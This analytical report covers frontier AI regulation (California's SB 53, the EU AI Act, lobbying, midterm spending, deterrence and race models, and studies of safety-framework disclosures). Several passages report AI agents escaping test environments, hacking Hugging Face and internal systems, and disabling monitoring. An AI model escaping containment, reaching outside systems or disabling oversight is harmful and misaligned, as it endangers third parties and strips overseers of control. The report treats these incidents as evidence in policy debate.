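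Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company would rewrite the section on state law and was working on ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. Mowshowitz reprints the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino also named two provisions Anthropic had added after the summer's incidents. One would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model. The other would require a company to report a model that broke out and gained access to outside systems, even if nobody was hurt. Mowshowitz, who otherwise condemned the draft, called the power over internal use a big improvement.

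The company also seems to have influenced a separate Senate bill. In October, Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl News report, based on unnamed sources, that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing their AI bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold.

### Election spending in 2026

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light national rules in place of state laws. Public First wants stricter rules and opposes overriding state laws without strong federal safeguards. The figures below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

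| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Money announced | $140 million committed | Over $80 million raised by June |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Favoured candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

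About half of the $80 million came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. CNBC counted less spending, about $34 million by Leading the Future and $39 million by groups that want more safeguards. Its count, reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, covers only federal races up to 20 October.

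Campaign spending did not reliably produce the results donors wanted. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 39 percent to 35, although his supporters outspent Leading the Future almost two to one. Leading the Future's high success rate is little evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates held safe seats. The group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, to the House.

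After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's donations, and he cancelled a second gift of $25 million. Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an Intercept analysis that found the two networks put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

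This spending can have had little effect on the state laws, because Newsom signed SB 53 only weeks after Leading the Future began, and the network campaigned against Bores after New York's law had passed. It is more likely to have an effect in the new Congress, where opponents of regulation have the easier task because a bill must pass both chambers and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. Legislators who watched the Bores race may also hesitate to sponsor a similar law, though public opinion gives them reason to fear voters more than donors.

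### Do companies use fear to win rules that suit them?

President Trump said that industry leaders do not normally ask for rules that would bankrupt them. AI executives may ask for rules because the rules would hurt their competitors more than themselves. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually "acquires" its own regulation, which then works mainly for its benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers AI especially vulnerable to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials do, and a few firms control most of the resources.

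Applied to catastrophic risk, the argument is that executives warn that AI could kill very many people, the public concludes that only a few trusted companies should build it, and the government then demands licences, audits and tight security. These cost roughly the same for a company of any size, so they burden the largest companies least. They are also hardest on developers of open models, which anyone can download, because these developers cannot monitor or switch off the copies that other people run. A rule that requires either could make open release impossible. Officials who are worrying about extinction also have less time for copyright or working conditions.

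Altman's May 2023 Senate testimony fits this account well. He proposed an agency that would license the most powerful systems and could revoke licences. Stigler's followers see licensing as a typical way for established firms to keep out new ones.

But OpenAI's private lobbying does not fit the idea that it wanted strict rules as a barrier against competitors. In September 2022 it told EU officials that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not "by itself" a high-risk system, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023). *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed this lobbying a month after Altman's testimony. The company then opposed SB 1047. If it had wanted such a barrier, it should have welcomed that bill, or at least tried to keep its tougher provisions.

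The thresholds also weaken the argument. SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on companies with higher revenue, and it imposes no duties on developers below its compute threshold. The rivals that such a law burdens are therefore mostly other large companies. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that the idea of regulatory barriers does not apply when a single training run costs a billion dollars, since the cost already keeps small firms out. The argument would be stronger if legislators lowered the thresholds or made licences compulsory.

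Opponents of regulation can also complain about capture in order to prevent rules, a tactic that *Reverse regulatory capture* names in its title. Wei and colleagues question whether some companies that make this complaint are sincere, and cite Andreessen Horowitz among others. But the worry can be genuine. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly because companies could gain influence over it even if no one were corrupt.

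Most of the experts in the 2024 interviews feared the opposite outcome, in which companies obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 100 news articles, where they marked 249 instances of 27 tactics, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and ignoring existing laws. The most common justifications, that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape, are arguments for fewer rules.

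They acknowledge that their count cannot establish how often capture happens. They drew a quarter of the articles from a collection focused on the subject, and the two readers of each article chose exactly the same tactics in only 21 cases before discussing their disagreements. Wei and colleagues also define capture more strictly, requiring both industry influence and a result that harms the public interest. Most of their experts did not think that American AI policy had been captured in this sense by early 2024.

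Legislators removed outside audits from SB 53 to satisfy opponents, which is probably the closest thing to regulatory capture in the laws on catastrophic risk. The industry's influence weakened the law, the opposite of what the argument about fear implies. Executives may believe their own warnings and still prefer the law that costs their company least.

### If a law copies what leading companies already do

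A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company might support a law like SB 53 if it required only what the company already did. The company could then avoid spending more on compliance while its competitors had to catch up. California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers already had safety frameworks, which raises the question of whose conduct the law changes. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a survey of companies' positions, judged SB 53 and New York's bill too weak to make much difference, although it noted that trusted experts were more hopeful.

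The law now requires laggards, such as the companies that missed the Seoul deadline, to publish a safety framework if they train a large enough model and earn enough revenue. Very few companies meet both conditions without already having a framework, so the effect is small. The revenue threshold that protects start-ups also exempts small developers that neglect safety.

Preventing the leaders from retreating could matter more. A company can abandon a voluntary promise whenever it becomes inconvenient, and a close race gives it a reason to do so. Anthropic used this argument when it endorsed SB 53, saying that without a law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. Under the law, a large developer can no longer withdraw its framework or stop publishing transparency reports. But it may replace a strict framework with a lenient one, as long as it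 publishes and justifies the change. The law therefore protects the practice of publishing a framework much better than it protects the promises inside. (A later section examines whether the leaders did weaken theirs.)

These two effects need different evidence. If the law makes laggards catch up, new documents should appear at companies that had none. If it stops leaders from retreating, outsiders will see the same steady conduct they would see if the law had no effect. The best evidence would be a company keeping a practice it had a strong commercial reason to drop, and being able to point to a legal duty as the reason.

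A law that copies leading companies' practices also leaves out whatever those companies have overlooked. SB 53 did not require developers to monitor models during training, and OpenAI asked for such a requirement only after its own models had escaped. Later drafters then copy the law. When critics complained that Anthropic's bill set the threshold of harm for blocking a model too high, Cimino answered that the threshold came from California law.

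## Why a law would change what a developer does

Complying with a safety rule costs something. A company may have to delay a release, move engineers off other work, or run a test whose results it would rather not have. The standard economic account of deterrence compares that cost with what the company can expect to lose by breaking the rule. A developer complies when

cost of compliance < (chance of detection × penalty) + other losses

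Detection here means every step required before the company pays, including an investigation and proof in court. The other losses include lost sales, reduced investor confidence and damages in lawsuits. Many managers also obey the law out of principle or habit, which the formula leaves out.

### Fines

An imaginary developer with $30 billion in annual revenue would have to spend $10 million to comply with a rule. The last column shows how likely detection must be for the fine alone to make complying cheaper than breaking the rule.

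| Rule | Maximum fine | For this company | Detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About $900 million | 1.1% |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| Federal draft of June 2026, violation lasting a year | $1 million a day | $365 million | 2.7% |

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum EU fine at 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. According to Freshfields' *Understanding fines under the AI Act*, the 3 percent applies to the turnover of the whole corporate group, so a small AI laboratory with a large parent could face a large fine.

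The imaginary company earns $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, in about 17 minutes. Even if California caught every violation, paying a single fine would cost the company $9 million less than complying.

Late in the legislative process, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Under the earlier figures, the fine could have reached 10 percent of a year's revenue for a developer at the threshold, fifty times the share it can reach now. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the fine applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers face none for neglecting their own duties.

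All these figures are maximums. The Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the imaginary company expected a fine of a tenth of the EU maximum, the required chance of detection would rise from 1.1 to 11 percent.

How officials count violations can matter as much as the size of the fine. SB 53 sets its maximum fine "per violation" but leaves unclear whether a document that is a month late counts as one violation or thirty. The Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026, would have avoided this ambiguity. Tech Times reports that it allowed fines of up to $1 million for each day a developer failed to comply or had misled its auditors. A company that had already broken the rule would then save up to $1 million for each day sooner it corrected the problem, whereas a single fine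 would be the same however long it waited.

The chance of detecting a violation depends on officials' technical expertise, which is of limited use if a company does not hand over its records. Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties. In late 2025 his office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 about the Hugging Face intrusion. He complained that it had sent little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

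Developers take a greater risk in the EU if they refuse to answer regulators. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The same 3 percent maximum applies to misleading answers and to denying officials access to a model.

### Losing a market

If the Commission restricted or withdrew a model, the company could lose more than it would from a fine. If the imaginary developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, it would lose about $16 million for every day its models were off the market there. After 55 days the loss would exceed the maximum fine.

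Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, officials may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. A developer that fears having to withdraw its model therefore has a reason to offer safeguards early, while it can still influence the terms.

The threat is weaker than it appears from the arithmetic, because withdrawing the model would also hurt the European businesses that rely on it. A company may also keep a product out of the EU altogether (a later section covers products that companies have withheld). SB 53 gives California no power to take a model off the market.

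### Public statements, reputation and investors

A company can get into legal trouble if the safety promises it publishes are false. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but older laws on business conduct may pose a greater legal risk to a developer.

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, claiming that the company had created a public nuisance and broken California's Unfair Competition Law. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

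Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He called the intrusion one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If the court counted each incident as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000. The $10 million in the example would require 4,000 violations.

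The state's other demands could cost OpenAI much more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Such an order could change how OpenAI tests its models, which a fine under SB 53 cannot do directly. But the claims rest on general state law, so the suit is not evidence that SB 53 deters anyone. SB 53 does not shield a company from such suits, because its duties add to those under other laws.

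Investors have even more money at stake. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), an August report found that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. If doubts about safety had reduced that half by 1 percent, the two companies would have lost about $1.8 billion in funding between them, twice the maximum EU fine in the example. But investors may worry more about a delayed model than about a danger that falls mostly on outsiders, and if so, they would press developers to move faster.

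Publicity works only if someone reads what a company discloses and can act on it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied laws that make developers describe their training data. It found three gaps: the required disclosures do not match the law's goals, officials cannot easily check them, and disclosure does not necessarily change what developers do. The paper compares these laws with nutrition labels, which let shoppers who dislike what they read buy other food. Disclosure is even less promising for catastrophic risk, because a person cannot avoid a pandemic or a failed power grid by choosing a different chatbot.

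Well before California sued, OpenAI responded to the intrusion by publishing a technical report, commissioning an independent one, notifying affected organisations and strengthening its safeguards. Bad publicity and the prospect of lawsuits probably contributed. The company also had a practical reason to act, because its agents had compromised its own internal systems, according to the attorney general's office.

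### Whistleblowers and injured parties

Employees can greatly increase the chance of detection because they see what happens inside the company. SB 53 makes it risky to retaliate against them. An employee who sues only has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. If the employee wins, the judge can make the company pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must also share internal safety complaints with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, which would make it hard for a director to claim later that they didn't know.

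The act offers whistleblowers no reward, and an employee who owns shares in the company may lose money by speaking up. A report also matters far more when the fine is large. Suppose an insider's report raises the chance of detection from 1 percent to 50 percent. The expected cost of one SB 53 violation rises from $10,000 to $500,000, still far below the $10 million cost of compliance. Under the EU's maximum fine, the expected cost rises from $9 million to $450 million, and compliance becomes much cheaper than a violation.

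People harmed by a model cannot sue a developer for breaking SB 53, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They would have to sue under ordinary law, such as negligence, which could still give developers a strong incentive to avoid causing harm. If victims can reliably win in court, a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage, the threshold in SB 53, has an expected cost of $10 million.

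Liability becomes less effective as the disaster gets larger, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If it is worth $500 billion, a disaster costing $1 trillion and one costing $10 trillion are equally ruinous to it. Nobody could sue after human extinction. This is one reason to regulate precautions in advance instead of relying on courts afterwards.

### The race between developers

The deterrence formula treats each company separately, but a company loses more by being cautious when its rivals are careless. A developer that spends two months on testing may lose customers, staff and investors to one that does not. If each expects the others to cut safety work, each has a reason to cut its own, even if all of them would prefer to move more slowly. A law can help by giving each company some assurance that its rivals must bear the same burden.

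*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem with a mathematical model of a race between two developers. The race lasts many rounds, and in each round the developers share the income from the products they already sell. Whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize, which they split if they tie. Each developer is either safe or unsafe throughout. Safety costs money and slows progress, but an unsafe developer that wins or ties may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains.

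In one of their examples, an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast and has a 60 percent chance of disaster. The prize is worth 100 per round, and their formulas give the first developer these average payoffs:

| First developer | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Two safe developers get 51 each, mostly from splitting the prize. If only one developer is unsafe, it takes the whole prize in fewer rounds. That would be worth 152 per round, but the developer keeps its gains only 40 percent of the time, so it averages 61. Whatever its rival does, a developer gets more by being unsafe. But if both are unsafe, they get 31 each, less than the 51 they would get if both were safe.

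This conflict between individual and shared interests occurs only at intermediate levels of risk. With the same speed advantage, the model has three zones:

- Below a 33 percent chance of disaster, both developers gain from being unsafe, and sanctions can make them worse off by slowing useful innovation.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, both would gain from being safe but competition pushes them towards being unsafe. Sanctions can help here.
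- Above 78 percent, the danger to their own gains is enough to make developers choose safety, so they need no sanctions.

Han and colleagues then add safe developers that punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, which also slows the punishers somewhat. They simulate a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. In the middle zone, punishment generally reduces unsafe development, even when it slows the punisher a fair amount. But punishment that slows its target a lot and the punisher only a little also suppresses risk-taking in the low-risk zone. Rewards for safe developers avoid that problem but usually reduce unsafe development less in the middle zone.

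The sanctions in that paper come from rivals. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds an outside institution such as the EU and finds the same trade-off. It proposes letting developers choose whether to make a binding safety pledge and punishing only those that break it. In the model, this improves safety in the middle zone without suppressing innovation in the low-risk zone.

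SB 53 looks similar to the pledge in the model because it binds a developer to its own framework, but it lacks two of the pledge's features. The model's pledge always commits a developer to full safety, whereas a real company writes its own commitments. The model's pledge also takes effect only if the rival makes it too, so no developer has to be careful alone.

The model's low-risk zone is misleading for catastrophic risk because the model includes only the developers' gains and losses, not harm to bystanders. At a 10 percent risk, two unsafe developers together average about 139 per round and two safe ones 102, so the unsafe race has the higher payoff in the model. But if a disaster also harmed outsiders by more than about 3.6 times what the two safe developers would earn, safety would be better overall. A catastrophe could easily do that much harm, so the case for regulation begins at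 a far lower risk than 33 percent.

The model also suggests that fines work poorly in a race with a very large prize. The first version, *To regulate or not* (2019), gives an unsafe developer some chance of being caught in each round. Han, Pereira and colleagues report that their results hold even if a developer that is caught loses everything it earned in that round. One round's income is trivial beside the prize, so speed matters more. If real developers see their race this way, an order that delays a model should deter them more than a fine of the same value.

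People playing a similar game also responded to their rivals' choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed 2,888 choices by 338 participants playing in pairs. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. A rival's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a participant would choose the unsafe option in the next round.

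Despite the paper's title, its evidence that falling behind makes people act less safely is weaker, since the effect was significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Both findings about rivals came from unplanned analyses. The participants were also risking their own payoffs in a short game, which is very different from running an AI company. Still, the results suggest that raising the penalty for one developer may achieve less than convincing it that its rivals will be careful.

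Companies might sometimes slow down without a law. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms whose AI can advance faster than safety research. Once capabilities are ahead of safety, the firms run a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both their profits. Starting level with each other and with safety research, the two do at least as well by keeping pace with safety as by racing when

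yearly disaster risk ≥ (1 − g) × profit growth

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, and profit growth is the yearly rate at which both firms' profits would rise if they raced. If safety research moves at half the top speed and racing would raise profits by 10 percent a year, the threshold is 5 percent. Two firms that cared only about profit would therefore prefer to race even with a 4 percent yearly risk of a disaster that destroyed them both. Most people would presumably want them to slow down at a much lower risk.

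In this model, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and restraint is the only stable outcome when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A law could be most useful at these levels, because a credible common limit would give both firms a reason to expect restraint. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their internal models can do, since a firm could build a large lead before its rival noticed. SB 53's summaries of risks from internal use are confidential, so they do little to reassure competitors.

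### How a law can reward the wrong conduct

A badly designed duty can give a company a reason to be less careful. Arnold and Llerena describe a law under which a company must report what its risk assessments find, but no rule sets a minimum standard for the assessments. The company can then report less by testing less thoroughly or skipping tests. SB 53 partly has this problem because large developers decide how thorough to make the assessments behind their quarterly summaries. The EU's Code of Practice has less of this problem because it sets minimum requirements for testing.

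Deadlines tied to a release are also a problem, because a company in a hurry may rush the assessment. Arnold and Llerena cite the testing organisation METR, which favours reports at regular intervals instead.

A company's disclosures can also be used against it in court. In his suit, Bonta cites OpenAI's report in October that agents used inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. He also notes that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which supports his argument that the intrusion was foreseeable. Officials have good reason to use such evidence, but other companies' lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to publish similar information. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit some reports in anonymous or combined form, so that companies that look for problems are not worse off for finding them.

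Making promises enforceable, as SB 53 does, gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that promises outside tests of every new model breaks its word the first time it skips one. A company that promises to "consider" outside tests "where appropriate" can skip all of them. The ban on misleading statements has a similar effect, because a specific claim is easier to prove false than a vague one. (The next section examines whether promises did become vaguer.)

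A company may even prefer to pay a fine for staying silent. Suppose an honest risk report would raise its chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit by one percentage point. Publishing would cost an expected $5 million, while not publishing would cost at most $1 million under SB 53. The EU's higher maximum fine makes silence much less attractive. The imaginary company with $30 billion in revenue could be fined up to $900 million for withholding information from the Commission, which is more than it would lose in the lawsuit.

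## What developers disclose, before and after the laws

Most measurements of what AI developers disclose use evidence from before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. At that time, little besides companies' own promises required them to disclose anything. Two assessments from 2026, and the documents companies wrote to comply with the new laws, give some idea of what has changed since.

### Promises to the White House

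In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights and report publicly on what their models can do.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the 16 companies could show they had kept these promises. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers.

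The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of them scoring zero. These scores are poor evidence of how secure the companies are. They had promised to publish information only under the commitment on public reporting, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences in detail. Wang and colleagues also note that some signatories largely do not develop models, so the promise to protect model weights hardly applied to them.

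The scores therefore measure how much companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. They also don't show whether a company would have done the same without making a promise. SB 53 now requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, so repeating this part of the search would test the law's effect on disclosure fairly directly.

### Transparency scores from 2023 to 2025

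The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a wider range of information. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each developer on 100 indicators, from the sources of its training data to its policy on whistleblowers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the third edition.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
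|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, which made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average. The later fall is also hard to interpret, because the researchers replaced some indicators and made others stricter for the 2025 edition, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, and had to collect the information themselves for six companies.

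Scores also fell at companies that the researchers had assessed before, so new companies cannot explain the whole drop. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had once published. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, when it was one of the three top scorers.

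IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The leading developers scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that hadn't, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. The Code may not explain this difference, because it was only months old and companies that are already more open may be more willing to sign.

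Many of the indicators concern copyright, labour or energy, which have little to do with catastrophe. Companies disclosed more about how they had tested their models for dangerous abilities. But they often gave too little detail for others to repeat the tests, and none adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model that has seen the questions in training can appear more capable than it is.

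### The quality of safety frameworks

A published framework may contain very little. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54 percent overall, so even Anthropic lacked many commitments that a competitor had already made.

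Every company, including Anthropic, scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. They typically used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most had almost no process for finding dangers not already on their lists. The companies mostly described research they hoped to do on preventing loss of control.

Anthropic did better on oversight, scoring 75 percent for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits.

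Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. They scored only whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. Outsiders therefore have little to hold a low-scoring company to, but even a high score would not prove that a company's models were safe.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators of safety practice. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and one of the experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which the California State Assembly lists among the sponsors of SB 53. Each expert could also decide how much weight to give the indicators, so the grades depend heavily on the experts' judgement.

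The experts graded the companies' frameworks, giving Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The institute found that all five had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit.

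SB 53 makes promises enforceable, which might have contributed to this retreat. Competition is more likely to be the main cause, because some of the companies made a pause depend on what their competitors do.

Overall grades did not improve much either. Of the eight companies the institute had also graded in winter 2025, only Meta received a higher grade, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek received lower ones. This comparison does not isolate the effect of any law, because the grades cover much more than disclosure and the 2026 edition added indicators on military use and major incidents.

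### How companies revised their frameworks

A company can publish a framework and later weaken it without drawing attention to the change. Zhu's *Silent Revision* measures how often this happens. For each pair of successive versions, the method has three steps:

1. List every commitment in the older version and find its counterpart in the newer one.
2. Decide whether the commitment changed materially, for example in what it covers, what triggers it or how strongly it binds the company.
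3. Read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and decide whether a reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that fail the last step. On the strict reading, a change fails if the account mentions the commitment, or commitments of that type, without making clear how it changed. On the lenient reading, it fails only if the account does not point to it at all. Zhu found 392 material changes in the eight revisions for which companies had published an account. Of these, 118 went unmentioned and another 134 were only partly announced:

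strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

lenient rate = 118 / 392 = 30%

For example, Google DeepMind's framework once defined a dangerous ability to speed up AI research relative to the pace of progress in 2020–2024, such as doubling it. The company said it had "sharpened" its definitions in the newer version, but that version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number.

Across all the revisions that Zhu traced, including those without an account, 75 percent of material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to about 48 percent. Meta's 2026 revision alone added 57 commitments. Companies were also less open about changes that might look bad. On the strict reading, they failed to announce 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings.

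| Revision | Material changes | Strict silent rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Completed before SB 53 took effect** | | |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% |
| **Completed afterwards** | | |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% |
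| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% |

The combined rate rose from 60 to 67 percent, but the two groups share only two companies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's rate rose, Google DeepMind's fell, and the rate for the two together went from 61 to 63 percent. The data are therefore not good evidence that SB 53 made revisions more or less open.

Zhu counts individual commitments. Counting changed sections of a framework instead lowers the strict rate from 64 to 49 percent.

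The coding is another weakness. A Claude model did the first pass on all 710 commitments, and Zhu then reviewed the doubtful cases. No other person independently coded the commitments. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, the strict rates were 52 and 55 percent, compared with 58 percent under Zhu's codes, so the main figure may be a few points too high. Anthropic, which makes Claude, made 42 percent of the 392 changes. But the share of weakenings stays between 67 and 78 percent when any one company is left out, so the finding on direction does not depend on how Claude coded Anthropic's changes.

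A redline, a copy with every edit marked, lets readers see what changed without relying on the company's summary. Anthropic has published redlines for five of the seven revisions of its voluntary policy, though not for the largest. Zhu checked one of them in full and found that it marked all five material changes, including two that were not clear from the accompanying text. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to its framework, but the company can give general reasons without listing each commitment it changed.

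### Documents written for the law

The clearest effect of SB 53 is a new kind of document, such as the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published on 19 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it planned to comply with the law. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. It also explains how Anthropic sorts models into tiers, protects their weights and responds to incidents.

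Anthropic wrote in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that much of the framework reflected practices it had followed for years. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that could go beyond the law. It also repeated its argument that the law would stop companies from quietly dropping their safety practices.

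The evidence since then only partly supports that argument. When Anthropic revised the voluntary policy in 2026, it explained at length why it was loosening promises that had applied regardless of what competitors did. But it left out 27 of the revision's 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. SB 53 did not prevent these omissions because Anthropic uses a different document to comply with the law.

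Outsiders also cannot fully check changes to the compliance framework. Its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the three earlier texts from its website, so readers have to trust the company's description of what it changed.

OpenAI also has two documents. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53, and the same document serves as the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements.

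Companies have a legitimate reason to keep two documents, because they may want to try stricter practices without risking a fine each time one fails. But with two documents, SB 53's duty to follow a published framework may not cover a company's most demanding promises. If a company broke one of those promises, California might have to rely on the ban on misleading statements instead.

The timing and wording of xAI's framework also suggest that SB 53 prompted the company to revise it. xAI (2025) last updated the framework on 30 December 2025, two days before the act took effect, and wrote in it that the framework complied with the act. The revision was small, as Zhu found only nine material changes from the August version, five of which were new commitments.

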